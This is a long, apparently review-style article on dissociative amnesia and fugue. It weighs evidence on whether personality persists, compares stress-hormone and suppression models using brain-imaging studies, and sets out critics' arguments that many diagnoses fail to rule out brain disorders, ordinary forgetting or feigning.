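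Knowing one's character is also different from having it. Rathbone and colleagues cite work by Klein and Lax, who found that people with severe brain damage often still know what they are like, such as that they are friendly. A patient could remain friendly without knowing it, or could stop being friendly and still know that he used to be.

After JH recovered from the amnesia, he still imagined fewer future events than the healthy men, and he rated his as less vivid and less emotional than they rated theirs. Missing memories therefore cannot fully explain his difficulty in imagining the future. The difficulty may have existed before the amnesia, or he may have been depressed in 2012, when the researchers did not retest his mood.

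### Relearning a past that feels like someone else's

Patients whose memory does not return can learn about their lives from other people, but the facts may not feel personal. AC relearned people, places and events from her earlier life, but none of them felt familiar, and the same was true of DD after his brain injury. Van der Hart and Nijenhuis describe a Holocaust survivor with no memory of her childhood. When her cousin told her what had happened, she could only imagine it as a sad story about another child.

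The loss of feeling is sometimes less complete. *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use* describes CC, a 42-year-old man who could not recall his school years or his wedding. He knew about his military service and his parents' divorce, and had fleeting, vague impressions of both. He also relearned some events.

Relearning makes it harder to tell whether character has persisted. Relatives who tell a patient about his past are also likely to tell him what he was like. If he starts gardening again because his wife says he always loved it, an observer may mistake this for a taste that survived. Behaviour in the first days, before anyone has identified the patient, is better evidence, but the people who see him then usually don't know what he was like before.

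### Tastes, habits and temperament

Some tastes seem to survive. Andrea had trouble recognising food by sight or taste, but he still disliked coffee and tomatoes. Markowitsch (2013), in *Memory and Self*, retells a nineteenth-century case in which a man of 24 lost his memory after gas poisoning. He did not know what marriage meant and could use only the simplest words, but he kept his courteous habits. When his memory returned three months later, his doctor, Dana, thought him "plainly just the same man as before". That remark describes him after he recovered, so it doesn't show that his character stayed the same during the amnesia. The poisoning may also have damaged his brain.

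Markowitsch lists "character changes" among the features of his patients, and NN is his main example. NN went out on his bicycle to buy bread rolls and kept riding for days, from the north of Germany to the south. He did not recognise his wife when she came to the hospital, but he went home with her and complained about the furniture and curtains. He had been a keen driver but now thought cars too fast for human beings and avoided sitting in them. He changed his job and his diet, and gained 15 kilograms while insisting that he was not hungry. In another case, a heavy smoker gave up cigarettes as soon as the amnesia began.

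These changes in specific tastes and habits can coexist with a stable temperament. Markowitsch thinks NN had always been easily led. Before the fugue, he had taken his wife's surname at her suggestion and gone along with a holiday they could not afford. During it, he entered a psychiatric hospital because someone from the Salvation Army suggested it, and a fellow patient later persuaded him to consider opening a restaurant. If Markowitsch is right, one of NN's most noticeable traits survived the loss of his memory. But Markowitsch chose these examples in hindsight, and most people who did not know who they were would probably accept advice from strangers.

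JH and his wife both thought he had become more irritable and less confident since his amnesia began. His wife's opinion is more useful than a hospital doctor's because she knew him well before and after it began. But JH had a history of depression and had been in serious financial trouble, and six years without memories of his past could make anyone irritable. Reinhold and Markowitsch described two patients who seemed emotionally detached to themselves and their relatives. The patients also did poorly on tests of processing emotion and working out what other people are thinking. They took these tests only after the amnesia began, so the results cannot show whether the detachment was new.

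The most dramatic change is in one of the oldest cases. Mary Reynolds, a reserved and sad young American, lost her sight and hearing for some weeks in the spring of 1811. Soon after they returned, she woke from a sleep of about 20 hours with no memory, and had to learn to read and write again. William James, who retells her story in the same chapter as Bourne's, describes her as cheerful and sociable in this new state. She later returned to her old state, with no memory of the interval, and then alternated between the two.

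This account is weak evidence. James relied on the physician Silas Weir Mitchell, who published his version in 1888, 77 years after the events. Reynolds may also have had a different condition. Some psychiatrists regard her as an early case of dissociative identity disorder, in which a person alternates between distinct identities.

The word "personality" can also mislead in this literature. Van der Hart and Nijenhuis write that patients lose their "premorbid personality", the one they had before the illness, but they mean a set of memories and mental functions with its own sense of self. A patient could lose a personality in this sense and remain as shy or generous as before.

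### The missing measurement

None of these studies includes a personality test from before the amnesia. The closest comparison comes from P.N., who took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory both during his amnesia and after it. This long questionnaire asks people whether statements about themselves are true. The average score on each scale is 50, and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60.

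P.N. scored above 70 on four scales both times, including those for hysteria and excessive worry about health. His depression score fell from 95 to 79, while paranoia rose from 59 to 79 and schizophrenia from 78 to 94, although clinical examinations found no sign of psychosis. Schacter and colleagues concluded that he had become slightly less depressed after recovering, but more suspicious and withdrawn.

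The second set of scores is not a reliable measure of his normal character. He had only recently remembered his grandfather's death, and the questionnaire mainly measures psychiatric symptoms, which can change within weeks. Some of its statements also concern childhood and family, and during the amnesia he could remember almost nothing about either.

A better study would ask relatives to fill in a standard personality questionnaire about the patient as he was before the amnesia, and again during it and after recovery. Their memories of him would be imperfect, and some would have an interest in presenting him as changed or unchanged. But researchers could at least compare several relatives' answers, and could give the same questionnaire to the families of neurological patients. Case reports alone are a poor guide to how common change is, because a doctor is more likely to mention that a keen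 driver has become afraid of cars than that a quiet man is still quiet.

Many patients keep most of their practical skills, and a few have clearly kept particular tastes or manners. Whether temperament usually persists is still unknown.

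## The view that stored memories are blocked

P.N. recovered his past after four days and JH after six years, which suggests that their memories had stayed in storage. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* (2025) makes this argument in terms of engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. It argues that patients who recover must have kept their engrams in a "silent" form and had only failed to reactivate them. Structural brain scans of these patients usually look normal, which fits this view. Recent clinical papers, such as those by Mavroudis and colleagues and Alfahal and colleagues, treat dissociative amnesia as a disorder of retrieval.

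Some missing memories may be permanently lost. Staniloiu and Markowitsch note that some patients regain most of their past but not the period just before the amnesia began. The brain may not have finished consolidating those memories, or making them last, so there may be nothing to retrieve. The same patient can therefore have some memories that are blocked and others that are lost.

Researchers who attribute the memory loss to a failure of retrieval also have to explain what causes that failure. Hans Markowitsch and Angelica Staniloiu think that stress hormones disrupt the coordination between the brain systems that retrieve memories. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman and the psychologist Michael Anderson think that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, suppresses retrieval.

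### Stress hormones

In Staniloiu and Markowitsch's account, recalling an event from one's own life normally takes two systems working together, mainly in the right half of the brain. A frontal system starts the search, monitors it and gives the sense of having been there. A temporal system, which includes the amygdala, supplies the emotion. The uncinate fascicle, a bundle of nerve fibres, connects the two, and it has a third more fibres on the right than on the left. The corresponding regions on the left retrieve facts. The amnesia then develops as follows:

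1. Repeated adversity, usually from childhood or early adulthood onwards, changes how a person's stress-hormone system responds. Genes, personality and early attachment to parents affect how much.
2. Years later, a new stressor raises the level of glucocorticoids, the group of stress hormones that includes cortisol. The stressor can be as minor as a light blow to the head.
3. The hormones disturb regions that are sensitive to them, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex.
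4. When the person tries to recall an event, the frontal and temporal systems no longer work in step. The memory is still in storage, but it does not come back as something the person lived through.

This would explain why a small shock can have a large effect. The model also has some support from neurology, because damage to the connections between the right frontal and temporal lobes can cause a similar loss of memory for personal events. But that evidence shows only that retrieval needs these connections, not that stress can interrupt them.

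Two features of the amnesia are harder to explain this way. People in a fugue lose facts about themselves as well as events, sometimes including their names, although the model assigns facts to the left side of the brain. Many patients also lose their memories of only one period of life. If hormones disturb retrieval in general, it is unclear why they would spare everything before a particular year.

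### Active suppression

Kopelman's model handles the second problem better, since a control system could in principle block some memories and let others through. Marsh, Apšvalka and colleagues, a team that includes both Kopelman and Anderson, describe a possible brain mechanism in *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* (2024):

1. A person under severe stress meets a reminder of an unwelcome part of their life, such as a colleague's face.
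2. The reminder begins to reactivate the stored memory, which increases activity in the hippocampus.
3. That activity triggers control regions in the right prefrontal cortex. People use many of the same regions to stop a movement they have started.
4. The control regions reduce activity in the hippocampus and other memory areas, and retrieval stops before the person recognises the colleague.

Marsh and colleagues presume that this happens with little or no awareness. They do not know why the mechanism would start blocking years of a person's memories, and they say this needs more research.

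Most of what psychologists know about retrieval suppression comes from the Think/No-Think task, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001. Participants first learn pairs of words, such as "lamp" and "violin". They then see the first word of some pairs repeatedly. For "Think" pairs, they recall the second word. For "No-Think" pairs, they keep looking at the first word but try to stop the second from coming to mind. The remaining pairs, which participants don't see at this stage, serve as a baseline. In a final test, participants try to recall the second word of every pair.

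Anderson and Green found that people recalled fewer of the suppressed words than of the baseline words. According to *Inhibitory control in addictive behaviors* (2025), later studies extended the result to emotional memories from people's own lives and to frightening thoughts about the future. Brain scans show more activity in the right prefrontal cortex and less in the hippocampus during No-Think trials. In one study, participants with a stronger negative link between the two regions later forgot more.

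The forgetting effect is disputed. In 2006, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues reported failed attempts to find it. In 2020, Wessel, Albers and colleagues reanalysed early replication attempts using many different statistical choices, to see how much the result depended on those choices. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues cite both papers in *The neuroscience of dissociative amnesia and repressed memory* (2025) as reasons to question how robust the effect is.

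This dispute has limited bearing on dissociative amnesia. Bulevich and colleagues looked for a lasting effect, in which people later have more trouble recalling a suppressed word even when they try. The suppression model depends mainly on the simpler claim that control regions can stop retrieval while a reminder is present. If patients can recover decades of memories intact, suppression cannot have done those memories much lasting harm.

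The difference in scale is a greater difficulty. Laboratory participants knowingly keep one word out of mind for a few seconds, on instruction, whereas a patient would have to keep out years of memories for months without knowing it. There is some evidence that suppression can begin without awareness. In a 2018 experiment by Salvador and colleagues, people had more trouble recalling words that had followed a No-Think signal too brief for them to notice. Staniloiu and Markowitsch also suggest that a patient might begin by avoiding certain memories deliberately and, with repetition, come to do it automatically. That would fit the case of FF, who could not say whether he had kept his German out of mind on purpose. But neither the experiment nor this proposal shows that suppression can cover a whole life history.

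The models can agree about the hippocampus and still disagree about the prefrontal cortex:

| | Stress-hormone model | Suppression model |
|---|---|---|
| Right prefrontal activity at rest | Low | No clear prediction, because nothing is prompting a memory |
| Right prefrontal activity when the patient sees a reminder | Low, or out of step with the temporal lobe | High |
| Hippocampal activity when the patient sees a reminder | Low, or out of step with the frontal lobe | Low |
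| After recovery | Normal | Right prefrontal activity no longer rises |

### Scans of patients at rest

The largest functional imaging study supports the first entry in the stress-hormone column. In 2009 Brand, Eggers and colleagues, including Markowitsch, scanned 14 patients with dissociative amnesia, 11 of them men, and compared them with 19 healthy people. They used positron emission tomography (PET) with radioactive glucose, which shows how much sugar each part of the brain uses. The patients used less glucose than the healthy group in the right inferolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. Four of them also did poorly on tests of executive control, and Staniloiu and Markowitsch report that these four had lost more memories of their past than the other patients.

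This is evidence that something differs in these patients' brains, but it supports the model only indirectly. This kind of PET scan adds up glucose use over many minutes, so it can show that a region is underactive but not that two regions are poorly synchronized.

The patients were also not trying to remember anything. Otgaar and colleagues point out that the patients were told only to relax and not think about anything in particular. People who lie still with nothing to do often think about their own lives, and someone who cannot remember their life has less to think about. The low glucose use could therefore result from the amnesia. Depression could also explain it, depending on who was in the sample. *What are the neural correlates of dissociative amnesia?* (Taïb, Yrondi and colleagues, 2023) describes the sample inconsistently. Its summary of the study says that people with a psychiatric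 or neurological history were excluded, but its quality table gives the study no credit for excluding them.

Taïb and colleagues searched for every study that had used functional brain imaging on patients while they were amnesic, and found 22, with 49 patients between them. Apart from Brand's study, all were reports of single patients or small series. The reviewers scored each study out of ten, with one point for each of seven precautions (such as controlling for medication, or giving enough detail for others to repeat the work) and up to three for the number of patients. Scores ranged from 3 to 8, with a mean of 4.9. Only five studies stated whether the patients were taking psychiatric drugs.

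The resting scans often, but not always, showed low activity in the right prefrontal cortex. One man had low glucose use in the left temporal lobe and left hippocampus. A woman of 30 had increased glucose use in the parietal lobes and the left frontal lobe. At least eight patients had normal blood flow while they were amnesic, though researchers compared only one of them with healthy people.

The scans after recovery are more persuasive. Six studies repeated some form of imaging once the patient's memory had returned, and in four the abnormal pattern had gone back to normal. At least some of the abnormalities therefore accompanied the amnesia and were not permanent features of the patients' brains. But they could have been caused by the amnesia, or by a depression that lifted at the same time. Researchers are also probably more likely to publish cases in which the scans changed than cases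 in which they were normal throughout.

Taïb and colleagues lean towards suppression. They contrast dissociative amnesia with post-traumatic stress disorder, in which patients cannot keep a memory out of mind, and suggest that the system that shuts out unwanted memories may be too strong in dissociative amnesia and too weak in PTSD. They found one study that had investigated this with the Think/No-Think task. In it, Tramoni and colleagues tested a man of 34 who had lost his identity, and the paper's title refers to "hyper-suppression". Taïb and colleagues considered a single case too little to support a firm conclusion.

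### Forgotten colleagues and remembered friends

To test the suppression model directly, researchers need to scan patients while showing them reminders of what they have forgotten. Kikuchi, Fujii and colleagues did this with two patients in Japan, in a study first published in 2009. Patient 1 was the 27-year-old man who had woken up not knowing who he was and still had a gap of four and a half years in his memory.

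Patient 2 was a 52-year-old man whose car had hit a guardrail on the way to work. He had a few bruises, and his brain scan was normal. A month later, while talking to a colleague on the phone, he realised he knew nothing about the company, his job or the person he was speaking to. He could recall nothing that had happened since he left high school 35 years earlier. He was in the middle of divorce negotiations and his debts were growing.

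For each patient, relatives and colleagues supplied photographs and names of 12 school friends he still remembered and 12 current colleagues he had known well but no longer recognised. In the scanner, he also saw photographs of strangers and scrambled images. He had to say whether he recognised each person and, if he did, to think about how he knew them and what they had done together.

The team scanned both men with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, then interviewed them under sedation with sodium thiopental. Patient 1 recovered almost all his memories except those from the six months before his amnesia, while patient 2 recovered none. The team then repeated the scans.

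Marsh and colleagues reanalysed these scans with specific predictions from the laboratory work. They used a map, based on 56 earlier studies, of the brain regions that people use both to suppress memories and to stop movements. They looked most closely at one region, the right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies towards the front of the upper, outer side of the frontal lobe. The table gives the signal for work colleagues compared with school friends.

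| Region | Patient 1, amnesic | Patient 1, recovered | Patient 2, amnesic | Patient 2, after treatment, still amnesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Higher (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.047) | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Left hippocampus | Lower, not significant | Lower, not significant | Lower (p = 0.037) | Lower, not significant |
| Right hippocampus | Lower, not significant | Lower (p = 0.032) | Lower, not significant | Lower, not significant |

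As the suppression model predicts, the prefrontal signal was higher for forgotten colleagues in both men, and it later fell in the man who recovered but stayed high in the man who remained amnesic. Other parts of the suppression network, including the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, were also more active for colleagues during the amnesia.

The hippocampal result is much weaker. During the amnesia, only one of the four comparisons was significant, and it would not have stayed significant after a standard correction for running four tests. In the patient who recovered, the right hippocampus was still less active for colleagues than for school friends, and by the researchers' own threshold this difference was significant only after he could recognise all of them. Low hippocampal activity on this comparison is therefore compatible with normal recognition.

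One reason may be that the forgotten people were also the recent ones. Patient 2 knew his school friends from at least 35 years earlier and his colleagues from his current job. Old friends and current colleagues might produce different hippocampal signals in anyone. Recency can't easily explain the prefrontal result in patient 1, however, because the difference had reversed by the second scan, when his colleagues were still recent acquaintances.

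A more serious objection is that recognising someone and failing to recognise them are different mental tasks. When a patient saw a school friend, he thought about events they had shared, which would increase activity in the hippocampus. When he saw a colleague, he had no such events to think about and may have searched his memory harder, which could increase activity in the prefrontal cortex. Both differences would disappear once he recovered, whatever had caused the amnesia.

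A patient also fails to recognise strangers, but has no memories of them to suppress. Failure to recognise a face therefore could not have explained a higher prefrontal signal for forgotten colleagues than for strangers. Marsh and colleagues did not report that comparison, and instead combined the strangers with the scrambled images as a baseline.

None of the significance levels is corrected for multiple comparisons. This matters a good deal for the whole-brain maps, which contain many thousands of points, because some will pass an uncorrected threshold by chance. It matters less for the dorsolateral region, which the researchers chose beforehand and where the differences were large. Even a very small p-value means only that the difference was reliable in that man's scan. It is weak evidence of how often other patients would show the same difference.

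### The twelve connectivity models

Marsh and colleagues used dynamic causal modelling because a rise in one region and a fall in another do not show that the rise caused the fall. The method compares how well different patterns of influence between regions account for the same scan. They built twelve models of the dorsolateral prefrontal region and the right hippocampus. Each combined one of four patterns of influence while the patient viewed pictures of colleagues (none, prefrontal on hippocampus, hippocampus on prefrontal, or both) with one of three places where the pictures could first take effect (the prefrontal region, the hippocampus, or both).

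One model did far better than the rest, with a probability of 0.9987. In it, the pictures acted first on the prefrontal region. Prefrontal activity reduced hippocampal activity, while hippocampal activity increased prefrontal activity. Studies of deliberate suppression have found the same two-way relationship.

The figure of 0.9987 is limited evidence because it compares the best model only with the other eleven. All twelve models contained the same two regions, so none could represent a third region that was affecting both. The researchers also selected data in a way that favoured the expected answer. They used only points in the prefrontal region that were more active for colleagues and only points in the hippocampus that were less active, so a negative link between the two sets is not very surprising.

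The blocking view must also explain how the brain selects whose recognition to block. To stop a patient from recognising his colleagues but not his school friends, it must tell the two groups apart before he recognises either. The suppression model tries to explain this by proposing that early hippocampal activity triggers the control regions. That does not fit easily with the best-supported model, in which the pictures act first on the prefrontal region.

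A case reported by Chechko and colleagues offers some support for recognition without awareness. A 41-year-old woman, scanned within a week of losing her memory, could not recognise friends and relatives, but her brain still responded distinctively to familiar faces. However, her hippocampus was more active for those faces, whereas the suppression model predicts less activity.

Even if Marsh and colleagues are right about these two men, the scans do not explain identity loss. Patient 1 first saw the researchers about a month after his amnesia began, and by then he had known who he was for roughly four weeks. Patient 2 forgot his job and his colleagues, but his case report mentions no loss of identity. The evidence concerns why a man might fail to recognise people from the missing years, and it does not show that the same mechanism can stop someone from giving his own name.

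Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that two patients are too few and call for replication. They also discuss a scan in which patient 1 pretended not to recognise people, which is relevant to detecting feigning. *The neurocognitive mechanisms underlying dissociative amnesia*, a thesis that includes the same reanalysis, describes an attempt to repeat the work with new patients. Recruiting the first three took two and a half years.

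### Whether low and high activity conflict

Brand and colleagues found too little activity in the right prefrontal cortex, and Marsh and colleagues found more than expected. Researchers have used both results as evidence that something is blocking retrieval.

The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a region could use little glucose at rest and still become more active when a reminder appeared. Brand's study compared resting patients with other people, while Kikuchi's compared each man's response to one group of faces and names with his response to another. The regions also differ somewhat. Brand's was lower on the side of the frontal lobe than the one at the centre of Marsh's analysis, although nearby lower regions were also more active in Marsh's patients.

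But there is little evidence that the two patterns occur together. Kikuchi's patients had normal resting blood flow. The closest example in Taïb and colleagues' review is a 39-year-old man whom Hennig-Fast and colleagues scanned at rest and during a recognition task. He had low glucose use in the right temporal lobe at rest, and increased activity in several regions during the task, including part of the left frontal lobe. Neither finding was in the right prefrontal cortex.

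Staniloiu and Markowitsch regard the two models as compatible and describe a proposal by Fujiwara and Markowitsch that would combine them. In this proposal, the brain's executive system uses so much of its capacity to keep stressful memories out of awareness that too little is left to retrieve ordinary ones. This would explain why patients lose harmless memories along with painful ones, which the suppression model fails to do. But it does not clearly explain Brand's result, because a system working at full capacity should use more glucose, or at least a normal amount.

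Combining the models also makes them harder to test. If low prefrontal activity supports the hormone account, high activity supports the suppression account, and both accounts can be true together, very few scan results could count against blocked retrieval. Its supporters could avoid this by predicting which region should be underactive at rest and which should respond to reminders, then scanning the same patients in both conditions, before and after recovery.

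### The dispute over brain regions

Otgaar and colleagues argue that brain imaging studies show no consistent result to explain. They collected 33 papers on brain regions involved in dissociative amnesia or repressed memory. The prefrontal cortex appeared in 19 (21 in a later passage), though the part involved varied. The temporal cortex appeared in 14, the hippocampus in six, the parietal cortex in four and the precuneus, a region at the back of the parietal lobe, in two. They also object that some patients had to listen for rare tones or tell real words from invented ones, which does not test memory of one's own life.

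The count is a poor measure of disagreement. It combines functional scans with structural ones, which would not show a temporary block. It also includes nine reviews, some of which cover the same patients as other papers on the list. A region might be missing from a paper only because the method used could not detect a change there.

The five papers that used fMRI allow a fairer comparison, but their findings do not agree much either. Kikuchi and colleagues found more prefrontal activity when patients failed to recognise people. Botzung and colleagues found less activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal region when a woman tried to remember events from her missing years. In Chechko's patient, the differences included the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Arzy and colleagues found the main change in the parietal lobe, and Glisky and colleagues found that FF's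 brain activity was mostly similar to that of healthy people. The studies used different tasks, so some variation is to be expected.

Taïb and colleagues' review includes two studies that resemble Kikuchi's, and these are the most useful comparisons. In one, Yang and colleagues showed a 22-year-old woman faces from the period she had forgotten, faces from a period she remembered, and the faces of strangers. Activity was lower in the hippocampus on both sides, as the suppression model predicts, but the review lists no increase in the prefrontal cortex. The insula was also less active, whereas in Marsh's analysis it was more active for forgotten colleagues.

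Yasuno and colleagues tested a 33-year-old woman on politicians who had become famous during the years she could not remember. She had more activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex and less around the right hippocampus. A year later, after she had recovered, activity around the right hippocampus was higher, but the right medial prefrontal cortex was still more active. In Kikuchi's patient 1, by contrast, the prefrontal response had disappeared. Reduced hippocampal activity is therefore the more repeatable part of the pattern, but it fits almost any explanation of why someone failed to remember.

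Markowitsch and Staniloiu replied to Otgaar and colleagues in the same journal issue. They said it makes little sense to count papers that mention "the prefrontal cortex", because the frontal lobe is the largest lobe of the brain and its many parts do different things. They compared brain regions to the members of an orchestra, who all contribute to one performance. They also objected to the critics' citing research that calls for thousands of participants. They have a good case here, because that research concerned weak statistical links between brain measures and behaviour across a population. A change in one patient's brain when their memory returns is a different kind of evidence, and can be informative in a small sample if it happens reliably.

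The rest of the reply also weakens their position. They write that parts of the prefrontal cortex are involved in nearly all conscious processing. If so, unusual prefrontal activity in an amnesic patient is weak evidence about the cause of the amnesia. In the article they were defending, *Dissociative amnesia – A valid construct for repressed memories*, Markowitsch and Staniloiu (2025) conclude that dissociative amnesia has "distinct neural correlates". That claim requires a pattern that recurs across patients and is absent in other conditions, but no one has yet demonstrated one.

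Otgaar and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal activity could come from patients deliberately keeping unpleasant memories out of mind. They present this as an alternative to dissociative amnesia, and separately question whether these patients had the disorder. But Kopelman and Anderson propose the same mechanism, except that in their account the patient is unaware of it. A scan that shows suppression cannot show whether the person intended it. The two sides may therefore disagree less about what the prefrontal cortex is doing than about whether the patient is aware of it.

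In a comment on the article, Convertino and colleagues point out that scans alone cannot show what causes the amnesia, and researchers would need to change brain activity and observe the effect. Taïb and colleagues suggest brain stimulation as a possible treatment, and it could also serve as this kind of test. If the right dorsolateral region is suppressing retrieval, temporarily reducing its activity should help patients recognise people they have forgotten. If retrieval fails because the frontal system is underactive or poorly coordinated, the same procedure should have no effect or make their memory worse.

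## The view that the diagnosis is mistaken

The search for a blocking mechanism assumes that patients have memories they cannot reach. A group of psychologists, several of them at Maastricht University, argue that researchers have seldom established this. They think doctors should first rule out four more ordinary explanations: the patient has simply forgotten, never formed the memory, has an undetected brain disorder, or is feigning. In *A Critical Review of Case Studies on Dissociative Amnesia*, Mangiulli, Otgaar and colleagues (2021) checked how well published case reports had ruled these out. They place the burden of proof on those who use the diagnosis and conclude that no case report has yet met it convincingly, though they do not deny that the disorder exists.

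### Why a report of memory loss can be wrong

Someone who says they cannot remember their childhood is judging their own memory, and the judgement may be mistaken. Mangiulli and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Belli and colleagues, in which people who had to retrieve more childhood memories then rated their memory of childhood as worse. In 2000, Read and Lindsay found that people who worked at remembering more about a past event reported having previously forgotten more of it than people who reminisced about it. Therapy that aims to recover lost memories could therefore give someone with a normal memory the impression of having had amnesia.

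When someone does not mention an event, the reason is also unclear. In 1994, Williams reported interviews with 129 women whose hospital records documented abuse 17 years earlier. In the interviews, 33 did not report the abuse and 16 denied it. Williams thought that ordinary forgetting could not fully explain this. But the women were between 18 and 31, so some had been very young at the time of the abuse and may never have formed a lasting memory. Others may have remembered it but been ashamed to mention it.

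*The elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia* (Huntjens, Otgaar and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some reports of amnesia come from beliefs about memory. A person might believe, for example, that remembering painful things would make them lose control of their life. People who hold such beliefs more strongly also report more dissociative symptoms. This finding only links two kinds of self-report, and the paper discusses dissociative identity disorder, not fugue.

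### The review of 128 cases

Mangiulli and colleagues looked for case studies published in English in peer-reviewed journals between 2000 and 2020. They left out older studies because it would be unfair to criticise doctors for omitting tests that were not yet widely available. They found 60 papers describing 128 patients aged 11 to 66.

| What the reviewers looked for | Relevant cases | Cases where they found it |
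|---|---|---|
| A traumatic or stressful event before the amnesia | 128 | 96 |
| Confirmation of that event from another source | 96 | 27 |
| Exclusion of dementia and other neurocognitive disorders | 128 | 96 |
| Exclusion of amnesia from brain injury | 128 | 49 |
| Exclusion of drug or alcohol effects | 128 | 18 |
| Exclusion of seizures | 128 | 2 |
| Any consideration of feigning | 128 | 40 |
| An actual investigation of feigning | 128 | 18 |
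| Consideration of ordinary forgetting | 31 | 2 |
| Exclusion of a failure to form the memory | 31 | 3 |

Only 21 of the 96 events were severe psychological traumas, 12 in adulthood and nine in childhood. In 32 cases the event had a physical component, such as a mild head injury. Most of the rest were troubles at work, family conflicts or legal problems. Mangiulli and colleagues ask why anyone would need to block out something as common as a broken career or an argument with a friend. They also warn that hindsight bias can affect the search for such events. These are good reasons to doubt that the events caused the amnesia, but they do not show that the patients could remember.

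The failure to discuss feigning is more damaging. In 25 cases, the patient was involved in legal proceedings or the amnesia was connected with them, but the authors did not discuss feigning in 16 of these. One such patient was in Brand's PET study. Police had previously arrested him for two rapes, and his amnesia concerned a new accusation of sexual assault.

The review measures what authors reported, which may differ from what doctors did. If a paper did not mention a precaution, the reviewers recorded it as absent. Some hospitals probably checked for seizures without saying so, and word limits may have forced authors to cut such details. The published cases may also be unusual, because doctors have less reason to write up a typical patient. The figures are therefore strong evidence that the case reports are poor, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses were wrong.

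The reviewers also checked the cases against six features from the DSM-5 description of the disorder. Only two cases had all six, and the reviewers found neither convincing. One was Chechko's patient, who could not recognise her friends and relatives. The reviewers suggested she might have had transient global amnesia, a sudden memory disturbance that usually passes within a day. That diagnosis fits her poorly, because transient global amnesia mainly stops people forming new memories and leaves them knowing who they are. The other patient had failed to repay money to a friend, and his doctors had not tested for feigning.

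The six-feature standard is also stricter than DSM-5. DSM-5 says that the forgotten information is "usually" traumatic or stressful and that patients are frequently unaware of their memory loss, but it requires neither trauma nor unawareness. If those two features are not required, the review's own tables give nine complete cases, which is still very few.

Mangiulli and colleagues make several recommendations for a convincing case report. Its authors would:

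- show that the patient meets each diagnostic criterion, and look for evidence of any stressful event;
- rule out ordinary forgetting, failure to form the memory, transient global amnesia and other brain disorders;
- investigate feigning with several kinds of test, and find out what the patient might gain;
- measure whether the patient habitually reacts to distress by dissociating;
- consider whether several causes acted together or in turn, as when a patient loses memories through a brain injury, detaches from the distress, and later exaggerates;
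- publish the details online if the journal has no room for them.

The reviewers accept that nobody can always rule out every alternative, and ask authors to limit their claims accordingly. The fourth recommendation is hard to reconcile with their complaint that researchers disagree about what "dissociation" means. For patients whose condition remains unexplained, they prefer the neutral name "amnesia of uncertain aetiology" (uncertain cause).

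### Brain disorders that doctors miss

In *That's what we call a psychogenic amnesia*, Jelicic, Merckelbach and Peters describe an 18-year-old patient who developed retrograde amnesia after a traumatic brain injury. The patient had psychological problems but no obvious neurological abnormalities. Specialists concluded that the amnesia was psychogenic, and the patient had a long course of psychotherapy. A thorough neuropsychological examination then indicated that the amnesia had an organic basis. In 2023, Jelicic advised doctors to rule out organic memory loss before diagnosing dissociative amnesia.

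*Is memory loss without anatomical damage tantamount to a psychogenic deficit?* describes a harder case, a man who lost all memory of his past, along with much of his general knowledge and the ability to read, write and count. He could still learn and relearned some of what he had lost, but his memory had not otherwise improved four years later. A neurological examination and three kinds of brain scan showed no damage, and his doctors found no psychological cause either. A doctor who assumes that every amnesia without visible damage is psychological would have diagnosed him without any positive evidence.

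The pattern of memory loss does not settle whether the diagnosis is mistaken. Ouellet and colleagues found very similar amnesias in DD, who had the nail-gun injury, and AC, whose amnesia seemed to have a psychological cause. Both losses were permanent and included some general knowledge.

In 2002, Lucchelli and Spinnler speculated that an injury might be too slight for a scanner to detect. Mangiulli and colleagues object that this explanation is untestable, since one can always propose damage that nobody can see. Yet they also tell journal editors to ask authors whether "undetected organic dysfunctions" could explain the amnesia. No author can rule out damage that no instrument detects, so it is more reasonable to ask doctors to exclude particular disorders with known signs, such as seizures.

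### The link with repressed memory

Much of the hostility to the diagnosis comes from a bitter dispute among psychologists in the 1990s over repressed memory, the idea that the mind can automatically shut a traumatic experience out of consciousness and release it years later. Some therapists used hypnosis and similar techniques to help adults recover memories of childhood abuse. Critics replied that these techniques could create false memories, which might lead to accusations against innocent people.

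In a 2025 exchange in the journal *Legal and Criminological Psychology*, Otgaar and colleagues argued that dissociative amnesia is largely repressed memory under a new name. Under both concepts, they say, a person copes with trauma by losing access to a memory, which stays in storage and can later return accurately. Their main opponents, Hans Markowitsch and Angelica Staniloiu, accept the connection. The title of their article calls dissociative amnesia "a valid construct for repressed memories".

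Markowitsch and Staniloiu defend the diagnosis partly by citing its long history and partly by citing the effects of stress on the body. They compare the condition with Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle that can follow an emotional shock. The comparison makes it more credible that distress can temporarily disable an organ that otherwise looks sound, but it does not show that distress can block memories.

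In reply, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia*, compare such cases to reports of UFOs. Pentagon investigators look first for balloons and aircraft, and a sighting is not evidence of aliens just because they cannot explain it. Doctors, they argue, should likewise look first for organic causes and feigning. They point out that some of the triggers Markowitsch and Staniloiu describe were blows to the head; one patient had banged his head against a metal door. They are right about what to investigate first, but a blow to the head explains the amnesia only if it could have caused it, and a mild blow ordinarily could not.

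Markowitsch and Staniloiu answered that a brain injury does not rule out dissociative amnesia and may help to bring it on, as in the two-hit hypothesis described above. They also accused Otgaar and colleagues of misreading the St Thomas' study. Otgaar's team had cited its high rate of past head injuries as if Harrison's team thought brain damage explained the amnesia. Markowitsch and Staniloiu are right about this, since Harrison's team had proposed a learning effect instead.

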